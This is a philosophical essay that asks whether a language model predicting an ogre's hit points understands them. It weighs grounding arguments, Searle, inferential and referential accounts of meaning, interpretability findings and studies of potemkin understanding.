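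Bender and Koller also tested their argument on GPT-2. When they asked for help with the bear, its suggestions included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. When they had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times, it gave seven, six, ten and five, and one off-topic reply. They argued that no pure language model could do this sum, but the pretrained models in the same study by Nikankin and colleagues show that they were wrong.

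A defender of Bender and Koller could say that arithmetic turned out not to need meaning. They accept that accurate translation would not require understanding if models learned to do it from form alone. The same argument is awkward for arithmetic, because they describe arithmetic as an external world into which a system has to interpret language. By that standard, a model that gets new sums right has connected text to something outside it.

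Their example of programming is even closer to hit points. They argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub can't learn to run a program, because the code doesn't show what programs do. They concede that the code includes unit tests, which specify the output a piece of code should give for a particular input. They count these as partial grounding, though they think a developer would have to build in the ability to recognise and interpret them. A game log consists largely of such tests, since it gives the old HP and the damage, then the result. Next-token training can use them without that built-in ability, because the result is itself the next token.

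### Seven kinds of parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the risks of large models, gave this debate its best-known slogan. "Stochastic" means random. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

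*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 LessWrong post, objects that people now use the slogan for at least seven different claims. The table applies each claim to the ogre.

| Name of the claim | What it asserts about language models | What it would mean for the ogre's HP |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They only chain tokens by how often they follow one another | The model writes whatever number usually came next |
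| Optimization-artifact | Their competence is brittle pattern-matching | The answer goes wrong in unusual logs |
| Unreasoning | They use the wrong kind of internal process | Heuristics that yield 33 are not subtraction |
| Frozen | They can't really update their beliefs | A house rule in the log changes nothing |
| Teleological | They have no goals of their own | The model isn't trying to win the fight |
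| Social normative | They can't answer for what they assert | The model can't take responsibility for a wrong total |
| Spiritual | They lack something beyond computation, such as a soul | Perfect record-keeping would still not count |

The Markovian, optimization-artifact and frozen claims are about the mechanic, and experiments can test them. Correct answers for new combinations of numbers count against the Markovian claim, which the post declares dead. They rule out the idea that the model gets its probabilities by counting which token followed which. But any model whose predictions depend on a limited stretch of preceding text is technically a Markov chain, with stretches of text as its states. A commenter also doubts that the 2021 paper equated language models with Markov chains.

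The post goes too far in calling the brittleness claim ill or dead, at least for small models. The chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity attacked were brittle in this way. The frozen claim fails whenever a model follows a stated house rule, though the Gemini models that filled in missing game rules did not always follow the written ones. The unreasoning claim depends on whether a bag of heuristics can amount to subtraction. The other three claims could all be true of a model that had mastered the mechanic.

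Another point from the comments is that the list omits the claim most relevant here, that a model's words have no connection to anything outside the text. A model could pass every test of the mechanic and still be open to that objection.

### What there is to know about a hit point

Suppose A and B play *Dungeons & Dragons* over the cable, with B as Dungeon Master. When the octopus takes B's place, it can keep track of the ogre's HP exactly as B would. A could test it with potions, misses and temporary HP, but no question about hit points alone would expose the octopus. She would have a better chance of exposing it by asking how to treat a real arrow wound.

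The octopus does so well because the rules create hit points. The D&D rules can't be wrong about hit points in D&D, whereas a medical textbook can be wrong about wounds, which existed before anyone wrote about them. Nobody has ever seen a hit point, so a player who knows the rules has no advantage over a model that has learned them all, at least when it comes to hit points themselves. Bender and Koller allow for this, since they accept that people can talk about abstract worlds such as bank accounts and file systems.

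Knowing what an arrow is, unlike knowing what hit points are, normally includes being able to pick one out from a pile of sticks. A wound bleeds, hurts and slows people down whether or not any text mentions it. A model that learned about injuries only from game logs would predict that a badly injured person runs at full speed until they collapse. Other texts could correct this, but the model would still depend on what people had noticed and written down. Pain presents a further difficulty, since many people hold that nobody knows what it is without having felt it.

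Someone in an online discussion similarly asked whether a model learns anything about sheep if we teach it to count them by adding up herds and it becomes good at completing "5 + 4 =". It learns hardly anything about sheep, because the same sums hold for goats and coins. At most it learns that herds add up, which isn't true of everything, since two drops of water can merge into one.

By the same reasoning, a model trained only on lines like "42 − 9 = 33" would have learned subtraction and nothing about hit points. It would be missing the rest of the game's rules, which are already text, whereas the missing knowledge about sheep includes wool, grass, lambs and many things that nobody has ever written down.

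Still, the formulas alone don't make a number a hit point total. Prepaid phone credit can follow the same ones, with calls as damage, top-ups as healing, a minimum of 0 and a maximum balance. The ogre's number is a hit point total because of its connection to arrows, ogres and deaths. The words for these things get their meaning partly from real arrows and real deaths, so a model might learn everything about how hit points work but less about what they represent in the story.

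Knowing what hit points are is also different from knowing how many this ogre has. If someone miscopies the number into the Discord chat, a player can check it against Avrae's record, but a model that has only the chat can't.

### Searle on numbers

Searle would reject this defence of the model, because he applies his objection to numbers too. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals", he writes, the computer prints 4 but has no idea that "4" means 4. He thinks that adding machines understand nothing at all about sums. So his argument is the same whether a symbol stands for a wound or for a number that exists only under the rules of a game.

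The example shows how Searle's demand differs from those of Harnad, Bender and Koller. They ask for a connection between symbols and something else, and with hit points there is very little outside the symbols to connect to. Searle asks for the causal powers of a brain. He regards intentionality, the way thoughts are about things, as a biological product like milk. He allows that other materials might also produce it, but says that running a program is never enough.

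A critic can ask what a person has when she knows that "33" means 33. She can count to it, place it between 32 and 34, and subtract with it, but she has never seen the number itself. If a machine could do all of that, Searle would still deny that it understands, and his main evidence is that he would understand nothing in the machine's place. That brings back the dispute about whether the person in the room is the right place to look for understanding, which the example of hit points doesn't settle.

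Searle also warns against confusing a simulation with the real thing, since a simulated fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood. Hit points are an exception. When a computer game subtracts 9 from the ogre's 42 HP, the ogre really loses 9 hit points, because subtracting hit points is the only way to lose them. Searle could accept this and still say that the game understands the loss no better than an adding machine does.

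### Meaning as a role in inference

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that text can be enough because a word's meaning lies in how people reason with it. In *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued along these lines that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. On this view, nobody can tell from a model's design, training data or objective whether it has meanings. Researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another, as they did when they edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

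A model has the concept of "HP" if it lowers the total by 9 after "hit for 9" and by 4 if that hit does "half damage", treats a creature at "0 HP" as fallen, and treats a healing potion as wasted on someone "already at maximum". A model that gets only the plain hits right has a small part of the concept.

The best objection is that such relations don't determine what a word is about. Suppose two groups in different cities play identical fights, roll for roll. Whatever a model can infer about one ogre, it can infer about the other, so those inferences can't determine which ogre its sentence is about. The phone credit example raises the same problem for whole systems of words. This objection does little to weaken the claim that a model can know what hit points are, because they are nothing more than their role in the rules, but it weakens the same claim about arrows much more.

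Pete Wolfendale, an independent philosopher, has recently defended language models by also appealing to the community of speakers. According to *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it."*, he accepts that current models have no beliefs, intentions or stable view of the world. But people talk meaningfully about black holes without having been near one, because they rely on experts. Wolfendale compares a model's output to a rumour, which people can interpret, question and trace even though it may have no single author.

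He does see a difference between models and people, who can give reasons for their views and change them when challenged. A Dungeon Master who writes 31 instead of 33 has to explain the number or correct it. A chatbot can also correct a total when a player objects, so for hit points the difference is smaller than it looks. But the chatbot may lack any commitment to the corrected number once the conversation moves on.

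### Words that already refer

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the history of the words in a language model's training text may be enough for the model's own words to refer to things. They draw on a tradition in philosophy that explains reference partly by a word's history in a community of speakers. For example, a child who has only heard the name "Aristotle" can ask who Aristotle was, and the question is about Aristotle because earlier speakers used the name to refer to him.

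If they are right, "HP" in a model's output refers to hit points because players have used it that way since Arneson's time, and the model learned the term from their writing. A log that mentions the ogre in one particular game could likewise make the model's next sentence about that ogre, a connection that the word's role in inference could not supply.

The account may make reference too easy, however, since a photocopier also passes on words with long histories. Philosophers in this tradition have often added that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people she got it from, and it isn't clear that a base model intends anything. Even if the model's words do refer, that shows very little about understanding, because the child who asks about Aristotle refers to him while knowing almost nothing about him.

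Each account supplies what the other lacks. The word's history can connect "HP" to the game people play, and learning the mechanic can provide knowledge of how hit points behave. A model that learned the full rules from players' logs would have both, so there is a fairly good case that it would lack nothing about hit points that Harnad, Bender or Koller could require. The case for "arrow" is weaker, because neither the word's history nor its relations to other words would let a model recognise an arrow.

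### Images and actions

Bender and Koller's argument applies only to models trained on form alone. They accept that photographs or records of interaction could help a model learn meaning, to the extent that these show what speakers intend. The photographs must be connected to the words, because a model trained on text and unrelated photographs still couldn't work out how many dogs in one are jumping.

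Captioned photographs could help a model pick out an arrow or tell a cut from a bruise. They add little about hit points, because a picture of a health bar above the ogre's head only shows the same quantity in another form. Acting in a game adds more, because the model can shoot the arrow, read the new total from the program, and check its prediction against it.

Studies of children also suggest that interaction matters more than pictures. Bender and Koller cite reports that Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German from it, and that infants picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a person but not from television. This is weak evidence about language models, because they learn grammar from text alone, which no child does.

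Searle imagined himself in a room inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the legs. He doesn't know this and follows the same rules as before, so he concludes that the robot understands no more than the original program did. He adds that anyone who appeals to the robot has already conceded that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. Harnad, Bender and Koller would readily agree. By their standards, a camera could supply much of the meaning of "arrow" and "wound", as the game's rules already do for "HP", but it is hard to see what a camera could record that would supply the meaning of "pain".

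## Which standards of understanding the predictor meets

People who agree about everything a model does with the ogre log can still disagree about whether it understands hit points, because they mean different things by "understand". Most of the dispute involves four standards.

| Standard | What it demands of a model that predicts the ogre's HP |
|---|---|
| Reliable performance | The right number in new and unusual fights, whatever happens inside the network |
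| Right internal organisation | The right number because the network represents the ogre's HP and applies the rule to it |
| Grasp of why | The ability to explain the number, say what would have changed it, and use the rule in new cases |
| Conscious comprehension | An experience of understanding, like the one a person has when a rule starts to make sense |

### Reliable performance

How reliable a model looks depends on the test. The shortcut "subtract the last number" does well on logs that mostly record plain hits, but it gets only one of the seven ogre logs right. A player can use a score on ordinary logs to estimate how often the model will go wrong in ordinary play, but the score on the seven ogre logs better measures how much of the mechanic the model has learned.

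A tester can also use a random sample of logs to estimate an upper limit on the model's error rate. A model that makes mistakes in at least 1% of logs has less than a 5% chance of predicting all 300 correctly in a random sample of that size. A perfect score on 300 logs is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but only for the kinds of log in the sample.

By this standard, understanding is a matter of degree, because a model can learn to handle plain hits and healing long before it can handle half damage with temporary HP. Strong recent models would probably do well on short fights with the rules written out, judging by the one-step results of Świechowski and colleagues. The chess and shuffling experiments suggest that a small network trained only on logs would do well in ordinary fights but badly in long or strange ones.

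### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) ask what would have to happen inside a network for it to count as understanding. They start from the widely supported philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, which depend on increasingly general connections.

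Conceptual understanding connects the many forms in which one thing can appear. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The intervention matters because Beckmann and Queloz count a feature as a concept only if the model uses it, as well as activating it whenever the bridge comes up.

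On this account, a feature is a direction in the activations. A layer can hold many more features than it has neurons because the directions can overlap slightly, though the overlap causes some interference. Attention brings in relevant features from earlier words, and the MLP adds related ones, so "cat" also activates "mammal" and "furriness".

A feature for hit points would have to respond to "HP", "health", the French "points de vie" and a picture of a health bar, but not to "HP" in a car advertisement, where it means horsepower. Strengthening the feature should make the model bring up wounds and healing in unrelated text. A large model probably has such a feature, because telling the two meanings of "HP" apart helps it predict text, but this is a guess.

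State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts. Some facts are fixed in the weights, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco or that trolls regain HP. Others change as the model processes a text, such as that this ogre now has 33 HP. For changing facts, Beckmann and Queloz rely mainly on Othello-GPT's internal record of the board.

They reply to a sceptic who compares that record to the jet streams in a climate model, which an expert could find in the model's numbers although nobody would say that the model understands them. They point out that linear probes can read the board and that editing that record changes the moves. In their own analysis, they plotted the directions that the probes use for the 64 squares and found that neighbouring squares landed near each other, in rows and columns like those on the board. They admit that they didn't test whether the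 network uses this layout, and that earlier researchers had found a weaker version of it even in probes trained on random data. The edits are therefore still the better evidence.

Researchers could check whether the model's directions for 32, 33 and 34 hit points lie next to each other in order. If they do, that would suggest the model represents hit points as a quantity rather than as unrelated labels.

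### A principle inside a small network

Principled understanding connects many facts through the rule behind them. The best example comes from a one-layer network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap round at 113 as hours do at 12. So 55 + 71, which is 126, wraps round to 13.

At first the network memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose suddenly to nearly 100%, a change researchers call grokking. This happened only when training included a penalty on large weights, which favours a compact method over many stored answers.

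The network had learned to place numbers on a circle and add them by rotation. In simplified form, it gives every possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* the score

score(*c*) = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

where the sum runs over five different values of *k*, each of which is a speed of rotation. For the right answer every cosine is 1, the highest possible value. At speed 1, the wrong answers 12 and 14 also score 0.998, which is dangerously close. Higher speeds separate them better but create false peaks elsewhere. At speed 2, for instance, 69 and 70 score 0.998. Only 13 does well at every speed, so adding the scores singles it out.

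Beckmann and Queloz argue that this circuit meets most of the conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because it unifies many facts and works for new ones. But it would be the wrong circuit for hit points. If an ogre with 42 HP took 60 damage, a version for subtraction would give it 95 HP, because −18 wraps round to 95. To have principled understanding of the mechanic, a model would need a compact method that also handles the minimum of 0, half damage and healing. Nobody has found such a method in a language model, and the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found covers only the subtraction.

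Avrae, the program that updates HP on Discord, poses a problem for the idea of principled understanding because it has a compact procedure that covers every case. Beckmann and Queloz speak of a model discovering the principle behind many facts, which would exclude Avrae, because programmers supplied its procedure. But if someone copied a trained network's weights into a new machine, the copy would have the same circuit without having discovered anything, and it would be odd to say that only the original understands. Beckmann and Queloz could also reply that Avrae lacks the concepts that the principle connects, though the network that learned modular addition has hardly any concepts either.

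Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish crystallised understanding, which a model acquires in its weights during training, from fluid understanding, which means working out a new principle on the spot. Suppose an unfamiliar weapon hits the ogre three times, taking it from 42 HP to 33, then 23, then 12. A model with fluid understanding would infer that each hit does one more point of damage than the last, and would expect a fourth hit to do 12 damage, leaving the ogre at 0. Beckmann and Queloz thought language models were weak at this, citing puzzles from the ARC series. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply during 2026, so that remark is now largely out of date.

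### A mixture of good and bad methods

Finding a circuit that embodies a principle doesn't show that the model relies on it. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, including memorised passages and shallow shortcuts as well as such circuits. They compare the output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and rarely consult one another.

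A model can contain a circuit that reasons correctly and still give the wrong answer, because other mechanisms can outweigh that circuit. In one line of research, models had a circuit that followed the logical form of an argument correctly. But they were less likely to accept a valid argument if its conclusion was implausible, such as "some apples are institutions", because other mechanisms responded to the content. The same could happen with a log that includes the rule that fire heals this ogre. If the ogre has 42 hit points and takes 9 points of fire, one circuit might apply the rule and raise the probability of 51, while a stronger association between fire and damage raises the probability of 33 more.

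Researchers can partly separate a model's recall from its reasoning. Merullo and colleagues sorted a model's weights by whether they matter for many inputs or only a few. Removing the second group suppressed word-for-word recitation and answers from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning.

Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people use shortcuts too, but they think people, unlike models, can override a shortcut and look for a few principles that cover everything. A model's good answers may come from a shortcut or from a sound mechanism, so they think its success justifies less trust than a person's. In the ogre example, the internal standard therefore applies to a particular answer and not to the model as a whole, because a model could use a sound circuit for plain hits and an association for fire.

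### Knowing why the ogre has 33 HP

Suppose a Dungeon Master tells a child that the ogre has 33 HP because an arrow did 9 damage. The child now knows the reason, but may not know how many HP the ogre would have had if the arrow had done 4. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that understanding why something is so takes more than a correct belief about the reason. The person must control the relation between reason and result, so that she can explain the result, do the same in similar cases, and work out the result from the reason. According to *The Object of Moral Understanding* (Dishaw, 2024), most recent work on moral understanding treats it as understanding why in this sense.

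A tester could ask what damage would have left the ogre at 40 HP if it took half damage from arrows. The answer is 4 or 5, because half damage rounds down. Someone who can only apply the rule forwards, from damage to remaining HP, would have to try damage numbers one by one.

On an account like Hills's, understanding depends on a person's abilities, however she acquired them, so next-token training is no obstacle in itself. But a small network trained only on logs has no explanations in its training data and can't produce any. It may have only what researchers on skill call procedural knowledge, or knowing how. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) traces the distinction between knowing how and knowing that to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. It gives the example of a tennis player, who can learn the technique of a serve as a set of facts but needs practice to carry it out. A network that always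 updates HP correctly but can't explain the updates would resemble a player who serves well but can't describe how.

Chatbots have an advantage in explaining hit points because they can repeat explanations from rulebooks and forum posts. Their explanations can also misdescribe how they got an answer. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, although internally it had used parallel pathways. This counts more against Claude's self-knowledge than against its understanding of addition, because Hills asks for an explanation of why the sum is 95, not of how Claude calculated it. People are also often wrong about how they reach an answer.

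A good explanation also leaves out what doesn't matter. *TempoBench* (2025) compares a model's ability to run a system step by step with its ability to pick out the causes of each step. Models without extended reasoning mostly failed by naming too many causes. The equivalent mistake in the game would be to explain the ogre's 33 hit points by the 9 damage, the knight's potion and the goblin's death. These models left out a needed cause in at most 3.2% of steps. Two reasoning models did better overall, but they left out causes in about 38% of a restricted set of steps.

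Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, sets a stricter standard. To understand why something is so, a person must be able to use the explanation to form rational intentions across a range of conditions. A player who grasps why the knight is at 3 HP can decide to drink a potion. A base model that only continues logs forms no such intention of its own, so it would probably fail. A chatbot playing the game comes closer, though whether its choices count as intentions is disputed.

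### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) studies models that can explain a concept and then misapply it. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades with no real village behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

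Mancoridis and colleagues start from the idea that short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Suppose a new player may make any of four mistakes: letting HP fall below 0, healing above the maximum, rounding half damage up, or treating temporary HP as permanent. That gives 16 possible sets of beliefs about the rules, and four questions, one for each mistake, are enough to identify which one the player holds. Mancoridis and colleagues call the smallest set of questions that does this a keystone.

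In their notation, an interpretation *f* sorts every possible use of a concept into valid and invalid, and *f*\* is the correct one. *F*ₕ contains all the interpretations that people might have. A keystone *S* is a minimal set of cases such that

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A model's possible interpretations, *F*ₗ, may include stranger ones. It might round down for ogres and up for knights, or fail to apply half damage whenever the number is above 20. Such a model could answer all four questions correctly without having the rule. It has potemkin understanding if it gets every keystone case right but gets others wrong. Exams designed for people are valid for models if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ.

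To look for potemkins, the researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to judge whether examples fit the concept, write an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

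| Task after a correct definition | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Writing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The rate for judging is double the error rate because a model that guesses yes or no is wrong half the time, and doubling makes a rate of 1 mean no better than guessing.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce examples and non-examples of a concept and, in a separate query, judge their own work. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and the reasoning model o3-mini in about 1.5%. In a further test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and graded the answers. The grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time. The researchers treat this as a lower limit on misunderstanding, because a model can wrongly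 approve its own mistake. But they had told the models to make some answers subtly wrong. A model that failed to make a convincing mistake would add to the disagreements even if it understood the concept.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that the study had no human comparison group and that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. It also says the study inflated its rates by doubling them, but its correction mistakenly halves all three rates when only the one for judging was doubled. Even with its lower figures, the post treats the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

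Some samples were also small. Each model wrote at most nine examples for game theory, and failure rates ranged from 22% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL. A definition alone is also a weak test of understanding. The researchers simulated stricter tests by also requiring several correct judgements, which improved later performance only modestly. This answers the worry about definitions fairly well, though it doesn't show how people would have done.

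### Explaining half damage and then forgetting it

The same design would work for hit points. *Dungeons & Dragons* calls half damage from a kind of attack "resistance". A tester would first ask a model what resistance does, and continue only if it answers that the creature takes half damage, rounded down. The model would then get these tasks:

- Complete a log in which an ogre with 42 HP and resistance to arrows takes an arrow for 9. The answer is 38.
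- Judge whether a log that puts this ogre at 37 HP follows the rule. It doesn't, because 4.5 rounds down to 4.
- Write a log in which a resistant creature loses exactly 7 HP. The damage has to be 14 or 15.
- Change one number in a faulty log so that it follows the rule.

A model that explains resistance correctly and then writes 33 in the first log has misapplied a rule it can state. To locate the error, the tester should also ask for half of 9 rounded down, and for 42 − 4. If both answers are right, the arithmetic isn't the problem. Repeating the test with knights, fire and larger numbers would show whether the mistakes follow a pattern like a person's. A model that omits resistance only for knights has a much stranger misconception than one that always omits it.

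For a base model, 33 could even be a good prediction, because Dungeon Masters sometimes forget about resistance. The test prompt should therefore include a statement that a program calculates the HP or, for a chatbot, an instruction to apply the rules exactly.

### Whether people would pass

If understanding required never misapplying a rule one can state, many experienced players would fail. A player may know that resistance halves damage and still forget it late in a long fight. A fair comparison would give people and models the same logs and compare both the number and the pattern of their errors. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they didn't test that judgement.

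There is some evidence that people's mistakes differ from models'. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), people and models stated the rules behind puzzles made of coloured grids. Of the 2,456 rules people gave, 90% were the intended ones, 5% were correct but unintended, and 5% were wrong. Models were less likely than usual to describe the grid in terms of objects when they found a correct but unintended rule, but people were not. This supports the claim that models have misunderstandings of their own, although it concerns only how they worded their rules.

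Later studies still find a gap between stating and doing. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two models in a game where competing sellers choose locations. GPT-4.1-mini described correct strategies roughly 30% of the time but carried one out in only 1 of 135 judgements. GPT-5-mini acted correctly between 7% and 26% of the time, depending on the setup. In its best setup, it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, but the paper still reports a 14.8% gap, apparently because the model described some strategies without following them and followed others without describing them.

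*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a "knowing-doing gap" when a model writes a correct algorithm but can't execute it. Most errors appear when the algorithm changes a variable's value, as every hit does to the ogre's HP. A model could therefore write a correct program for the fight but lose track of the HP when it works through the fight itself. It can avoid this by running the program, much as players do by using Avrae.

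Finding the relevant rule is a further difficulty. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) tests whether models can select a few rules from large collections and apply them to a case. When a tester puts the rule about resistance right before the ogre log, the model does not have to find it.

Reasoning seems to help with consistency. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), which compares models on questions about what characters know, reasoning models had their clearest lead on a test that gives credit only if all the linked questions are right. But in the potemkin study, o3-mini almost never contradicted itself about examples and still disagreed with the expected grades 33% of the time in the grading test. The models in that study all date from 2024 or early 2025, so its rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

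### The best case on each side

One can argue that a capable model understands hit points because it can apply the rule to new numbers, follow a house rule, explain the result and describe what a miss would have changed. In smaller models, editing an internal record changes the output to match, which is evidence that such answers can come from a representation of the situation. The rules are all there is to know about hit points, so a system that can use all of them this way has nothing left to learn. This argument treats understanding as a matter of performance, organisation and grasp of why. Its weakness is that it combines evidence from different models, since researchers edited the records of small networks, while the explanations come from large chatbots that have been through post-training.

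The best argument against the model is that even if all its answers are right, they don't show what the same answers would show in a person. A person who correctly answers a few good questions about resistance has one rule that she applies everywhere, but a model may use a different method for each kind of question. Neither its answers nor the discovery of one circuit that works as expected can rule this out. The chess models that collapsed under attack and the potemkin results are both consistent with this possibility. The argument assumes a strict form of the standard of internal organisation, which requires a single method for all cases.

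I think the strict form asks too much. By that test, a person who knows 12 − 9 by heart but works out 42 − 9 on paper would not understand subtraction. The objection is stronger if it requires only that a model's different methods agree. For hit points, agreement is fairly easy to check, because the rules are few and a program can generate as many logs as needed. A strong model that passed would meet the first three standards to a high degree, though part of its success would probably come from post-training. Prediction alone probably gives a model reliable performance in ordinary fights and some of the right organisation, but much less grasp of why unless its training text includes explanations.

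### What experience would add

None of this shows that a model experiences anything when it processes the ogre log. The philosopher Galen Strawson compares a French speaker and an English speaker who both listen to the news in French. They hear the same sounds, but the French speaker's experience is different because he understands them. To meet the standard of conscious comprehension, a model would need something like the French speaker's experience.

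A tester could confirm that the model meets the other three standards without learning whether it has any experience, because none of them is defined in terms of experience. Reliable performance concerns outputs, internal organisation concerns causes within the network, and grasp of why concerns what the model can do with an explanation. People, too, can have an ability without the experience that usually accompanies it. In a condition known as blindsight, some patients with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects far more accurately than chance while insisting that they see nothing. But these patients detect much less than sighted people do and seldom act on what they detect without prompting, so blindsight doesn't show that someone could have every ability of a sighted person without the experience of seeing.

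We rely heavily on what other people report when judging whether they understand something. A chatbot's report that the rule "finally clicked" is much weaker evidence, because its training text contains many descriptions of that feeling and post-training also shapes how it talks about itself. A denial is weak evidence for the same reasons.

Some philosophers deny that conscious comprehension is a separate standard. Dennett argued that once we have explained everything a system can do, notice and report, no further fact about its experience remains. On his view, a system with all of a person's abilities would also be conscious. His view doesn't imply that a predictor of HP is conscious, because tracking an ogre's HP is a tiny part of what a person can do.

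Searle rejected the separation for the opposite reason. He held that a state can be about something only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. On this view, a machine without consciousness only behaves as if it understood, however well it explains resistance, and the other three standards are tests of imitation.

Even Searle's view doesn't require a conscious experience for each subtraction. A Dungeon Master may subtract 9 from 42 and write 33 while thinking about something else. She still understands hit points, because she could turn her attention to them at any moment. The dispute is therefore about whether the model could have experiences at all, and the number it writes in the blank isn't evidence for either answer.
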